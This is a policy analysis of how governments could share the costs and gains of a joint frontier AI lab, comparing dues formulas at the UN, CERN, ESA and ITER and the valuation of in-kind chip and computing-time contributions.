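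The simplest rule is to repay each member's costs and divide the gain in proportion to what each paid. Suppose Y, the richest member, pays 50% of the bill, X pays 40% and Z pays 10%.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Who would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 60 | 25 | 15 | Nobody |
| Nash bargaining | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | Nobody |
| Share of money paid | 40 | 50 | 10 | X and Z |

Under the payment rule, X gains nothing by joining, and X and Z together receive 50, although they could make 60 without Y. The rule would work better if the members paid roughly in line with what they contributed in other ways.

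Nash bargaining and the Shapley value give similar divisions in the table, but they differ when a pair becomes stronger. If X and Y could make 90 together rather than 70, the Nash division would stay the same, since it depends only on what each member can make alone. X and Y would receive a total of 83.3 and leave. Under the Shapley value, they would receive 91.7 and stay. If the pair could make 95, however, their Shapley share would be 93.3, slightly too little to prevent them from leaving, even though other divisions would satisfy everyone. A treaty that used either rule would still need a separate check that no group could do better by leaving.

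### Unknown values, rival members and sunk costs

These calculations need numbers that nobody has. They require seven figures like those above for three members and 31 for five, nearly all of them about labs that will never exist. Members also have a reason to exaggerate what they could make alone. If X persuades the others that it could make 52 alone instead of 40, its Shapley share rises by 4 and its Nash share by 8. A cruder rule based on how much cash each member has paid may appeal to negotiators because everyone can check those amounts.

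Fixing percentages in advance avoids a dispute over the final sum, but if the lab's expected value falls, some members may do better without the others. Suppose X, Y and Z agree on 60%, 25% and 15%, and the joint lab then looks likely to be worth 80 instead of 100. X and Y would receive 68 together. If they still expect to make 70 as a pair, they are better off without Z.

The standard theory also assumes that a group's gain does not depend on what everyone else does. Serrano mentions more general models without this assumption but leaves them aside. This is a serious omission for frontier AI. If X and Y build a lab without Z, Z may lose 10 because its companies fall behind, rather than staying at 0. It would then accept a much smaller share than 15 to be let in. Rivalry can also reduce the gains of those inside the lab. X may value a model less once Y has it too, so admitting another member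 can leave existing members worse off even though copying the weights is free.

Access to a model is also hard to divide like a sum of money. In *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025), partners pool data and receive access, possibly restricted, to a model trained on it. One partner's access does not use up another's, so giving Z more need not mean giving X less. The members would be deciding how far to restrict each other's access instead of how to split 100.

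The last difficulty is timing. Once one side has spent money it cannot recover elsewhere, the other can reopen the bargain and demand more, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose X and Y spend 60 on a data centre in Z's territory. The lab will produce 160, for the same net gain of 100 as before, and Z has agreed to take 15. Once the building stands, Z threatens to cut off the electricity. X and Y could save only 30 by moving the chips, so the other 130 now depends on Z's cooperation. If the two sides split that equally, Z gets 65. X and Y get 95, or 35 after their costs, which is half of what they could have made without Z, so they won't build there if they expect this.

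A joint lab would be exposed to this because it would spend so much of its money before it had a model to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes that the United States and its allies pool funds for such a project, estimates that a computing cluster costs roughly ten times as much as a training run. The threat can also come from members that have contributed very little. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that alliance treaties usually leave the division of costs for later. Once the treaty is signed, the large members lose their strongest source of bargaining power, the threat to leave the small ones undefended.

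Members can reduce the risk by settling the division before they spend anything, and by building in stages so that less is at stake at once. The short life of AI chips may also help. Z gains 50 by breaking the agreement, but loses 15 for each later generation of chips that X and Y take elsewhere. After four generations it would have lost 60, and would have been better off keeping the agreement.

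## How treaty organisations set each member's dues

Many treaty organisations agree on each member's percentage of the budget before they spend anything, and most start from national income. They differ in what they deduct from that income, whether they cap the largest payer's share, and how much of the budget is voluntary.

### The United Nations scale

The United Nations divides its regular budget among its members using a scale that lasts three years. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets out the rules for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from gross national income, the total a country's residents and companies earn in a year. The UN averages this over three years and over six, then combines the two results, so one unusual year has little effect. Poorer countries get a deduction for foreign debt.

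Countries with low income per head get further relief. If a country is below the world average, the UN counts only part of its income:

counted income = income × (1 − 0.8 × gap),

where the gap is the shortfall as a fraction of the average. A country at half the average has a gap of 0.5, so the UN counts 60% of its income. This makes a large difference to populous countries. India and the United Kingdom had economies of about the same size in the years behind the current scale, but India pays 1.1% of the budget and the United Kingdom 4.0%.

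Finally, the UN limits each member's share of the budget. Every member pays at least 0.001%, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%, and no member pays more than 22%. Only the United States, with about a quarter of the world's income, reaches the ceiling. China comes next at 20.0%.

The five-member lab could also give relief for low income. If D's income per head were half the members' average, the lab would count D's economy as $2.4 trillion instead of $4 trillion, and D's payment would fall from $4 billion to about $2.5 billion. The other four would make up the difference, with A paying $30.8 billion instead of $30 billion.

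### CERN's yearly table

CERN recalculates its scale of contributions every year from each member's net national income at factor cost. CERN's *Barème des contributions pour 2011* defines this as gross national income less the wear on buildings and machines and less indirect taxes, plus subsidies. CERN converts each year's figure into Swiss francs and averages three years. The 2018 scale used incomes from 2013 to 2015. These figures are old, but using them lets members learn their percentages in June instead of December, and averaging makes the percentages change slowly.

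CERN's 2026 table refers to revised arrangements of December 2025, but the CERN Council's record shows that the document it cites is the yearly cost index. The method for setting dues appears to date from December 2009.

| Member | Share of CERN's 2026 dues | Payment (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 252 million |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 186 million |
| France | 13.0% | 160 million |
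| Italy | 9.6% | 119 million |
| Estonia | 0.2% | 2 million |
| All 25 members | 100% | 1,232 million |

Germany's economy is about as large as C's, and it already pays dues set by formula to two treaty organisations. Its CERN dues are roughly $300 million a year. According to DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025), it is also providing about €1.3 billion for the compulsory programmes of the European Space Agency (ESA), or roughly another $300 million a year if spread over five years. C would owe the lab $5 billion a year, about eight times the two combined. Germany's record is therefore good evidence that a government will accept dues set by formula, but weak evidence that it would accept dues this large.

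Countries can start paying part of their CERN dues before they become full members. Romania paid 35% of its full contribution in 2011, while it was still a candidate (CERN, *Scale of Contributions of the Member States for 2011*). New members also make an entry payment. Slovenia's, made partly in kind when it joined in 2025, was 1.25 times its full yearly contribution (Brouwer 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*). On the same terms, a sixth lab member with an economy the size of E's would pay about $1.2 billion to enter and slightly under $1 billion a year after that.

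CERN waived Ukraine's contribution for 2026 because of the war and had the member states cover it in proportion to their shares. This was easy to agree on because Ukraine owed only about a million francs. If the lab excused C, the other four would each have to pay 9% more, an extra $2.7 billion for A.

### Compulsory and optional programmes at ESA

ESA uses a formula for part of its budget and lets members choose what to pay towards the rest. Under the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1983), every member must help pay for basic activities and the science programme. Each member's share is based on its average national income over three years, up to a ceiling of 25%. The Council can temporarily reduce a member's dues in special circumstances, such as low income per head. The science programme will receive €3,787 million over five years,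 which ESA (2025) puts at about €1.70 a year for each European citizen.

The other programmes, which include rockets, exploration and Earth observation, are optional. A member takes part unless it formally declares that it isn't interested. The convention also provides for an income scale for these programmes, but participants can agree on a different arrangement, and in practice they choose their own amounts. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each government pledged at the ministerial meeting in November 2025. Italy pledged €835 million to exploration and France €342 million, although France has the larger economy. Belgium accounts for 41% of the money in a programme for scientific instruments, compared with 2.8% of CERN's income-based dues, while Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom pay nothing towards the instruments programme.

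Optional payments can bring in a lot of money. Governments pledged a record €22.3 billion at the 2025 meeting, according to ESA (2025). Payload's *ESA secures record funding levels at 2025 council of ministers* reports that Spain doubled its pledge from €920 million in 2022 to €1.85 billion. But the total is hard to predict. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said the agency typically gets 90% to 93% of what it asks for. An 8% shortfall at the five-member lab would be $4.8 billion, nearly C's whole payment. Single programmes can fall much further short, and even in the record year, pledges to exploration covered only 79% of its planned budget.

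A joint lab could copy this division. All five members might pay for safety research and administration according to their income, and those that wanted a frontier model might also pay to train it. ESA's convention entitles a member to the products of any programme it has helped fund. A similar rule would give B a reason to subscribe to training, provided that the lab withheld the model from members that hadn't paid for it.

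### Capital in development banks

Development banks ask for capital instead of yearly dues. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, founded on China's initiative, began with $100 billion of capital and allotted shares mainly by the size of members' economies. Members pay in a fifth of the capital they subscribe. The rest is callable capital, which they owe only if the bank needs it to meet its debts.

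Suppose the five-member lab had capital of $300 billion on the same terms. C would subscribe $25 billion, pay in $5 billion and remain liable for the other $20 billion. All five together would pay in $60 billion.

A bank can operate for decades on such a sum because it lends the money and gets it back with interest. The lab would spend it in a year. The lab could then borrow against the other $240 billion, but the members would have to pay in the capital after all if its revenue did not cover the loans. This method is therefore better suited to data centres that earn rent than to research that may never earn anything.

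### A ceiling in a club of five

A ceiling on each member's share of the dues keeps an organisation from depending too heavily on its largest payer. To apply one, the lab first calculates dues in proportion to income. It then lowers any share above the ceiling to the ceiling and divides the excess among the other members, again by income, repeating this step until no share exceeds the ceiling.

With a 40% ceiling, A's share falls from 50% to 40%. B accounts for two-thirds of the combined economy of the four members other than A, so it takes on two-thirds of the excess and also ends at 40%. The table compares this capped scale with the ceilings used by ESA and the UN. The last column shows each member's yearly benefit from the lab in the earlier model. Payments and benefits are in billions of dollars.

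| Member | No ceiling | 40% ceiling | 25% ceiling (ESA) | 22% ceiling (UN) | Worth of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) | 15 (25%) | 13.2 (22%) | 60 |
| B | 20 (33.3%) | 24 (40%) | 15 (25%) | 13.2 (22%) | 40 |
| C | 5 (8.3%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (25%) | 13.2 (22%) | 10 |
| D | 4 (6.7%) | 4.8 (8%) | 12 (20%) | 13.2 (22%) | 8 |
| E | 1 (1.7%) | 1.2 (2%) | 3 (5%) | 7.2 (12%) | 2 |

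Under the UN's ceiling, four members with very different economies would pay the same amount, and E would pay 0.72% of its economy while A would pay 0.04%. C, D and E would all pay more than the lab is worth to them, so they would stay out. ESA's ceiling would have the same effect. Both ceilings work in their own organisations because many other members share the amount that capped members don't pay. With only five members, a 20% ceiling would make everyone pay the same, and a lower one would leave part of the bill unpaid.

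The 40% ceiling is workable, since every member still gains, but members would disagree about the lab's size. A would now pay 40 cents of every extra dollar and receive half the benefit, so in the earlier model it would want a $94 billion lab, while the other four would want one of about $42 billion.

### Votes

Most treaty organisations tie votes only loosely to dues. In the UN General Assembly and the ESA Council, each state has one vote however much it pays, but ESA suspends a member's vote if its unpaid dues exceed a year's contributions.

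CERN protects large payers in its Finance Committee, before the Council votes. When the committee considered Ukraine's dues in 2022, a recommendation needed the support of two-thirds of the member states, together paying at least 51% of contributions, according to CERN (2022). The Council's decision then needed two-thirds of the member states, regardless of how much they paid. ESA applies a stricter test to a new phase of an optional programme, which needs the support of two-thirds of the participants, together paying at least two-thirds of the contributions.

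In the five-member lab, a two-thirds majority is four members. Under proportional dues, B, C, D and E together pay 50%, so CERN's 51% rule would let A block any recommendation. With the 40% ceiling, they pay 60% and could go ahead without A. A would save $6 billion a year but lose its veto. Under ESA's two-thirds rule, A would keep its veto and B would gain one, because if either opposed a recommendation, the remaining members' dues would fall short of two-thirds of the total. The members would therefore have to negotiate the ceiling and the voting rule together.

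Development banks tie votes much more closely to money. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank allocates most votes in proportion to the shares each member holds. China has a little over a quarter of the votes, so it can block decisions that need a three-quarters majority.

### Fair return in contracts

Governments are more willing to pay dues if some of the money comes back to their own companies. Under the fair return rule, a member's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the member paid. ESA's convention measures this with a return coefficient:

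return coefficient = member's share of contract value ÷ member's share of contributions.

If an ESA member pays 10% and its firms win 8% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8. The ideal is 1, and the Council may not set the minimum below 0.8. ESA gives more weight to contracts of greater technological interest, so it can't make up a member's share with building work alone. It holds a formal review every three years. If a member is below the minimum and remains below it a year later, correcting the imbalance takes precedence over the normal rules for awarding contracts.

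In practice, all members get between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. The article credits the geo-return rule with encouraging generous contributions, but adds that it can make programmes more complicated, slower and more expensive. In a report for the European Union, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called the rule a major obstacle to competing in the launch industry.

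Fair return would be harder to achieve for an AI lab than for ESA, because so much of the lab's money goes on one product. Servers make up about 60% of the yearly cost of a data centre. If firms in A supply all the servers and nothing else, A receives 60% of the contracts for 50% of the dues, a coefficient of 1.2. The other four can reach 0.8 at best, which is ESA's lowest permitted minimum. With the 40% ceiling on dues, A's coefficient rises to 1.5 and the others' falls to 0.67. Weighting by technological interest would probably widen the gap.

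The members would also have to agree on where a chip comes from. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* assigns a product to the country where firms make it or carry out the last major transformation. ESA considers where a company has its registered office, management and research, and where the work takes place. An Nvidia chip designed in California and made in Taiwan could count as Taiwanese at CERN and largely American at ESA.

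ESA is trying a looser version, called fair contribution, in a programme to develop new launch companies. Firms form whatever partnerships suit the job, and governments then adjust their payments to match the contracts their firms win. SpaceQ's *European Space Agency DG Aschbacher highlights 2026 milestones in annual address* reports that governments pledged more than €900 million, far more than ESA had sought. Under this rule, A's contribution would rise to 60% of the lab's computing bill if its firms won 60% of the contracts. The lab could then buy the best chips and still answer the complaint that A profits at the others' expense. But A would have to accept an open-ended bill, and might prefer to let its companies sell to someone else.

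### What income leaves out

Income is used to set dues largely because it is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it is a poor measure of what a country can do for an AI lab. Taiwan, whose economy is not far from E's in size, makes most of the world's advanced chips. On an income scale, it would owe the same 1.7% as a country with the same income that makes none, although the lab could hardly replace Taiwan as a supplier. A government that controls chip exports would also get no credit for allowing those exports.

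An income scale also doesn't reflect how much each member uses the lab. Intelsat based members' shares on their use of the system. Suppose D sends a fifth of all queries. If the lab split the $17 billion cost of running models according to use and the remaining $43 billion according to income, D would owe about $6.3 billion instead of $4 billion. Charging by use is fairer to light users, but it makes dues less predictable and may discourage members from using a model they have already paid to train.

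Finally, two countries with the same income can have very different alternatives to joining. If one already has a leading AI company and the other has none, the first has less reason to join, and a scale that charges both the same amount may not attract it. ITER's members avoided this problem by negotiating fixed shares, with a larger one for the host. A lab with five members could do the same, or start from income and negotiate a few exceptions. Such negotiations would be much harder among the UN's 193 members.

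### Exchange rates, inflation and revision

To base dues on income, an organisation has to convert every member's income into one currency. The UN uses market exchange rates except where they would badly distort a country's income. For the current scale, the responsible UN committee chose adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. Since 1997, the European Space Agency has used each year's average exchange rate, under its *Resolution on the Review of the Agency's System for calculating the Scale* (1997).

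The delay in the data can hurt a member whose currency falls. Suppose B's currency loses 20% against the dollar. B still owes $20 billion under the old scale, but paying it costs 25% more in B's own currency. Once the scale fully reflects the new rate, B's economy counts as $16 trillion and its dues fall to $17.1 billion, only 7% more in its own currency than before the fall. With three-year averages and old data, that adjustment could take five years or more.

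Someone also has to bear the exchange-rate risk on members' dues. The UN collects dollars but may accept part of the dues in other currencies. ESA's convention lets each member pay in its own currency. A lab that did the same would have to change most of the money into dollars to buy chips, and would lose money if a member's currency fell against the dollar before the exchange.

CERN raises its members' dues each year to match its costs, within limits. CERN's *Proposal for future arrangements for the indexation of Member States’ Contributions* (2009) set out a corridor of 0% to 2% for the annual increase, after an unexpectedly high cost index had alarmed the Finance Committee. The Council adopted the corridor principle that June, and the increase for 2026 is 0.39%. ESA's science programme gets a larger increase of 3.5% a year on top of inflation, which the agency calls historic.

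Neither rule would raise a lab's budget fast enough to keep it at the frontier. After four annual increases of 2%, a $60 billion budget would reach $65 billion. At 3.5% it would reach $69 billion, before inflation. Annual doubling would require $960 billion. These rules protect an organisation from rising prices, but the lab would need permission to buy far more each year.

Such permission is hard to get. ESA's members must agree unanimously on the compulsory budget for each five-year period, and they negotiate the next budget towards the end of the third year. Under the same rule, E could block an increase for the whole lab while paying 1.7% of the bill. In ESA's optional programmes, a participant may leave if costs exceed the agreed budget by more than 20%, excluding price rises. A lab with a five-year budget of $300 billion and costs that doubled every year would pass that threshold in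 the third year.

Changing the percentages is easier than changing the total. ESA's Council adopts a new scale every three years by a two-thirds majority, and CERN's Council approves a new calculation every year. The time between updates matters more when sums are large. If B's economy grew by 5% a year and the others did not grow, B's proper share would rise from 33.3% to 36.7% in three years. By then, a scale that had not been updated would undercharge B by $2 billion a year. Members can dispute the method itself for much longer. When the UN General Assembly adopted its current scale, it asked its experts to review how to measure members' capacity to pay and report back by late 2027.

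## Paying in chips, computing time and equipment

Fair return rules bring a member's money back to its firms through the lab's contracts. Paying in kind does this more directly, because the member buys from its own companies and gives the products to the lab. A parliament that refuses to send $5 billion abroad may well approve spending the same sum at home. A member can also contribute things it already owns, such as time on a public supercomputer, which costs it little extra if the machine would otherwise be idle.

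A lab that accepts equipment or computing time instead of money gives up some control. It can't shift funds to other uses when its plans change, and it depends on every member delivering the right equipment on time. Five governments that each buy a fifth of the servers will also get worse prices than one large buyer. Large scientific projects have dealt with these problems for decades.

### ITER's work packages

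The ITER Agreement of 2006 divides construction of the fusion reactor among seven members. The European Union, as host, provides five-elevenths, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States one-eleventh each. Members make about 90% of these contributions in kind. The negotiators split the machine into work packages, such as magnets and cooling systems, and gave each package a fixed value in ITER's own unit of account, which equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices. Each member orders its parts from its own firms and earns credit toward its contribution as it reaches agreed milestones.

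Each package earns a fixed credit, whatever the member spends on it. For a package valued at 100,000 units, a member gets credit for $100 million at 1989 prices, even if its firms charge three times as much. The member that makes the part therefore pays for any overrun. In 2014 American government auditors reported that the estimated cost of the United States' contribution had risen from $1.1 billion to about $4 billion, while the American share of the project was still one-eleventh. This rule let the members agree on shares without agreeing on what a magnet costs in seven different economies.

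Delays affect every member, however. Europe was going to make seven of the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, but it fell behind, and in 2016 the members moved two of them to South Korea. The first Korean section arrived in 2020 and the first European one in late 2024. Some of the Korean sections had edges that did not match the specified shape closely enough for welding, and cooling pipes on another component cracked. In 2023 ITER had to lift out a module it had already installed. Its 2024 schedule moved the start of research to 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost. ITER's managers blamed the pandemic as well as defective parts.

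Members also wanted their own industries to learn the same skills, so they divided some of the work very finely. Six of ITER's seven members made superconducting cable for a single set of magnets. An AI lab would have less trouble with defects, since chips are mass-produced and ITER's parts are mostly the first of their kind. But late deliveries would be a bigger problem than they are for ITER, because a chip that arrives five years late is nearly worthless, while a magnet is still just as useful.

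### Deliveries to CERN's collider

Several countries outside CERN helped to build its Large Hadron Collider, including Canada, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The American contribution was capped at $531 million, with $200 million for the accelerator and the rest for two detectors. Part of the accelerator money paid for CERN's purchases from American suppliers.

In 2001 CERN found that the Large Hadron Collider would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. The non-members had promised fixed amounts, so their contributions stayed the same. CERN and its member states bore the overrun, which CERN covered by cutting other research and borrowing. ITER instead makes the supplier of a part bear any overrun on that part.

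Fixed contributions also left CERN exposed to faulty equipment. In March 2007 a magnet assembly from Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a pressure test in the tunnel because its supports could not withstand the force along its length. Fermilab designed a reinforcement and helped install it. The failure was one of several setbacks that led CERN to cancel a trial run planned for that year.

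### Barter on the International Space Station

The station's partners went further in their 1998 agreement, which asks them to keep exchanges of money to a minimum and to barter where they can. Europe, for example, had Italian industry build two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for a space shuttle launch of its Columbus laboratory. Europe also owed 8.3% of the shared operating costs, and covered much of this by sending five cargo ships to the station between 2008 and 2014. It later built the propulsion module for NASA's Orion spacecraft to cover further operating costs.

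Barter lets partners trade without agreeing on a price, but it causes problems if one side stops wanting what the other offers. Japan was building a centrifuge module for NASA in exchange for the launch of its own laboratory, Kibo. NASA cancelled the module in 2005, when Japan had already done much of the work, but still gave up three shuttle flights' worth of cargo space to launch Kibo.

Late deliveries were also expensive on the International Space Station. No permanent crew could move in without Russia's Zvezda module, which contained the first living quarters. It reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, because the Russian government had not paid the builders. NASA paid for a backup module. It also paid Russia for research time on the station, and that money helped keep the work going. A partner that supplies an essential part can be in a strong position to ask for help even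 when it falls behind.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. It is the closest thing so far to a joint lab that governments pay for in computing time. According to the Élysée's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power than universities can provide. Telecompaper expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

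EFAI's founders announced three figures:

- More than €1 billion to start the lab.
- €800 million over five years from private partners, including AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl.
- 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers in the participating countries.

The private partners have made a commitment, while the countries are only "planning" to provide the computing time.

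The €1 billion probably does not include the computing time. The Élysée mentions the GPU-hours after the money, as something the countries are *also* planning to give. If the €1 billion did include them, €200 million would remain after the private €800 million, which would value the 500 million GPU-hours at 40 cents each. At the prices used earlier for a one-gigawatt data centre, an hour on a new chip costs about $1.60, or €1.40, including the building and electricity. The public computing time would then be worth about €700 million, and the total would be €1.5 billion even without any public cash. The figure could still include the computing time, since "more than €1 billion" could describe €1.5 billion and hours on old chips are cheaper, but counting the two separately fits the wording better.

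A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so EFAI could complete about three such runs a year on similar chips if it did nothing else. The European Union's planned gigafactories will each have at least 100,000 chips, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). If the €1 billion has to last five years, EFAI will have roughly €340 million a year, including its computing time, which is less than 1% of what the five-member lab spends.

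France, Germany and the Commission had earlier intended to launch a similar project, the non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative, in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a comment by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). If EFAI grew out of that plan, it launched at least eight months late. CFG wanted resources to go to the most promising research regardless of country, and suggested mixed-nationality teams to help with this. It also warned that the partners would have to settle disputes over intellectual property and moving data across borders. A country that provides computing time on its own machine may want its own researchers to use it, which would defeat much of the purpose of pooling.

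### What a contributed GPU-hour is worth

How much computing EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours would provide depends on the type of chip and how GPUs are counted. LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, has nearly 12,000 AMD chips of a type released in 2021 and could provide the whole amount by itself. Its planned successor, LUMI-AI, will have ten times the AI computing capacity, according to *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026). Each LUMI chip contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs, so LUMI could supply either 100 million or 200 million GPU-hours a year, depending on whether one counts chips or processors.

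A lab could value such contributions by purchase price, market rent or performance. Suppose D offers 100,000 two-year-old chips that cost $35,000 each. A new chip costs the same and does twice the work. An hour on an old chip rents for 80 cents, and the rent falls by 30% a year.

| Basis | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 100,000 × $35,000 | $3.5 billion |
| Market rent, three years | $0.70 billion + $0.49 billion + $0.34 billion | $1.5 billion |
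| Performance | equal to 50,000 new chips × $35,000 | $1.75 billion |

The purchase price of equipment is easy to check against an invoice, but crediting members at that price rewards them for handing over old machines. Market rent reflects what the lab would otherwise have to pay, but it usually includes the building and electricity, so the lab should deduct their cost if it provides them itself. Rents can also jump when chips are scarce, and a member with a large cloud industry could influence the prices that determine its own credit.

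Performance is the best basis for a lab that wants to train models. The lab picks a reference chip and converts everything into hours on it:

credited hours = hours delivered × speed relative to the reference chip × share of time the chips actually work.

If D provides 100 million hours on chips half as fast as the reference chip, and they work 90% of the time, it gets credit for 45 million hours. The members would still argue about the speed test. One chip may be faster at arithmetic and another may have more memory, so their ranking can change with the AI model. The lab should therefore test chips on its own training software instead of relying on the manufacturer's figures.

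It also matters whether members promise hours of computing time or money. If EFAI's members provided the same machines for five years and the value of an hour fell by 30% a year, the fifth year's hours would be worth 24% of the first year's, and all five years together would be worth only 2.8 times the first. France, by contrast, has committed a sum of money. It will order €100 million worth of computing capacity at a planned gigafactory on its territory, according to Agence Europe. That sum will buy more computing if prices fall before France uses it.

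Stating a gift in money can also exaggerate its size. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to the Genesis Mission, an American public research programme. If a company charges customers $3 for an hour of computing that costs it $1.60 to provide, a gift worth $2.4 billion at list price costs it about $1.3 billion. A joint lab that accepted such credits as dues would do better to value them at the discounted price a large customer would pay.

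### When the chips arrive late

Suppose D owes $4.8 billion, its share under the 40% ceiling, and pays entirely in chips that arrive two years late. If the value of a chip falls by 30% a year, an assumed rate, they are worth

$4.8 billion × 0.7 × 0.7 = $2.35 billion.

If the lab still credits D with $4.8 billion, it is $2.45 billion short. D may even have gained from the delay. If it bought the chips just before delivery, it spent $2.35 billion to settle a $4.8 billion debt. ITER's fixed credits would be a bad model here, because they don't account for a part losing value.

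D could instead buy $4.8 billion worth of new chips two years late. They would do about twice as much work as the original order, and financially D would owe only interest, about $1 billion at 10% a year. But the lab would have gone two years without the computing power and lost its place at the frontier, which interest payments would not restore.

A government that starts looking for a supplier only when its dues are payable could realistically face a two-year delay. The tender for LUMI-AI opened in May 2025, the buyers signed the contract on 31 August 2026, and Hart expects the machine in the second half of 2027. The gigafactories are on a similar schedule. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, the winners should be known in early 2027 and the first sites should open within 18 months of signing.

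### Different chips in different places

Even chips that arrive on time may not work well together as one large machine. In most large training runs, groups of chips process different pieces of text, exchange the adjustments they calculate, and wait for each other before the next step, so the slowest group sets the pace. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, half of them twice as fast as the others. If it splits the work equally, the fast chips are idle half the time and the lab loses a third of its computing capacity. It can give the fast chips more work, but it then has to keep adjusting the split as chips fail or slow down.

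Software adds to the difficulty because Nvidia and AMD chips use different programming tools, and engineers have to tune a model's code for each. According to Rißka in *LUMI AI Factory*, LUMI-AI and a large French system will use only AMD chips. Hart describes other major European projects as centred on Nvidia. A lab that accepted time on all these systems would need engineers for both types of chip and would probably have to keep each training run on one type.

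The distance between data centres is a harder limit. The European Union's public AI computing is spread over 19 data centres from Finland to Spain. If EFAI's members divided its 11,400 chips evenly among them, each centre would have 600. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per adjustment, each exchange of adjustments involves two terabytes of data, which take 40 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits per second. If the calculation before each exchange takes ten seconds, the chips do useful work only a fifth of the time.

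Sites can exchange results less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that separate groups of chips could each train for about 500 steps before combining their results, with little loss of quality in a small model. In the example above, the groups would train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 40, so waiting would take up less than 1% of the time. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with ten billion weights on up to 112 chips across three continents. Both models were far smaller than frontier models. The copies of a model become different from one another between exchanges, and it is less clear how much this would harm a model a hundred times larger. Google has trained frontier models across several of its own data centres, but it controls the chips, the software and the fast links between sites.

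Chips scattered across several sites are more useful for work other than the main training run. A lab runs many small experiments that can each fit on one site, and a site can answer users' questions without exchanging data with the others. In some later training, a model also attempts thousands of separate problems, which chips can work on independently. The five-member lab could therefore accept computing time on E's existing supercomputer for experiments, but require that any equipment for its main training run be of the chosen type and installed at the chosen site.

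### Export licences

A member willing to deliver chips may still need another government's permission. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and the United States government can require a licence to export their advanced chips. eWeek reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with both companies and with Qualcomm, another American chip designer, to help the gigafactories get chips. Such letters set out a plan to cooperate, but do not normally oblige a company to deliver or a government to grant a licence.

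In a joint lab, the government that controls the chip licences might also be a member. Suppose D orders American-designed chips and A, which licenses them, holds up the shipment. D then falls into arrears because of a decision by A, which may be pressing for something else. D may also need a second licence to move the chips to a site in C, and A may restrict who can use them remotely. A should therefore approve the sites and users for the whole project before the others place their orders. If A later refuses a licence, the treaty could suspend D's deadline and make A pay for replacement computing time.

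### Contract terms

The lab can avoid much of the trouble by deciding what it needs before members offer anything. It would publish a list of acceptable chips, with the network equipment and software they require, and could refuse everything else. Members could still buy the chips from domestic suppliers, but few countries make suitable ones. Most members would therefore spend less of their contribution at home than ITER members do.

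A member should get credit for chips only once they are working. The lab would install them, run its own training software on them for several weeks, and set the credit from their measured performance and their market value at that time. If D's chips were then worth $2.35 billion, D would owe the other $2.45 billion in cash. A deadline would limit this gap. After a six-month delay, D's chips would have lost about $0.8 billion of their value, and if D had to pay in cash at that point, the lab could start buying its own. If a member paid in computing time, the contract would also need to guarantee long uninterrupted blocks on many chips at once, because 100 million hours in short gaps between other users' jobs are no use for a large training run.

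The lab also needs cash for costs that equipment can't cover. ITER's central organisation had little cash of its own for most of its early years, and the members created a reserve fund for design changes only after the project was in trouble. Staff and other costs outside computing account for $18 billion of the five-member lab's $60 billion, so at least 30% of dues would have to be in cash. D would have to pay at least $1.4 billion in cash and could contribute no more than $3.4 billion in chips.

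## Where the data centres stand and what the host pays

Any member can supply chips or cash, but the data centres have to stand on some country's territory. The host country of a joint scientific facility usually pays a larger share than it otherwise would, though the size of this host premium varies a good deal.

### What hosts pay for science

The table covers ITER and three other facilities. The European XFEL is an X-ray laser near Hamburg. The European Spallation Source, in Lund, Sweden, produces neutrons for research and handles its data in Copenhagen. JUPITER is a German supercomputer that belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme.

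| Facility | Host | Share of building costs | Share of running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | France | 9.1% (Europe as a whole 45.5%) | about 7% (Europe 34%) |
| European XFEL | Germany | 57% | depends on its shareholding and use |
| European Spallation Source | Sweden and Denmark | 47.5% | 15% |
| JUPITER | Germany | 50% | about 50% |

France's share of ITER looks small because the European Union pays most of the host premium. France still covers as much of the construction as China or the United States does, and has committed €170 million for 2026, according to Fusion for Energy's *Decision of the Governing Board Adopting Budget 2026* (2026). France also pays into the EU budget, which funds the rest of Europe's share.

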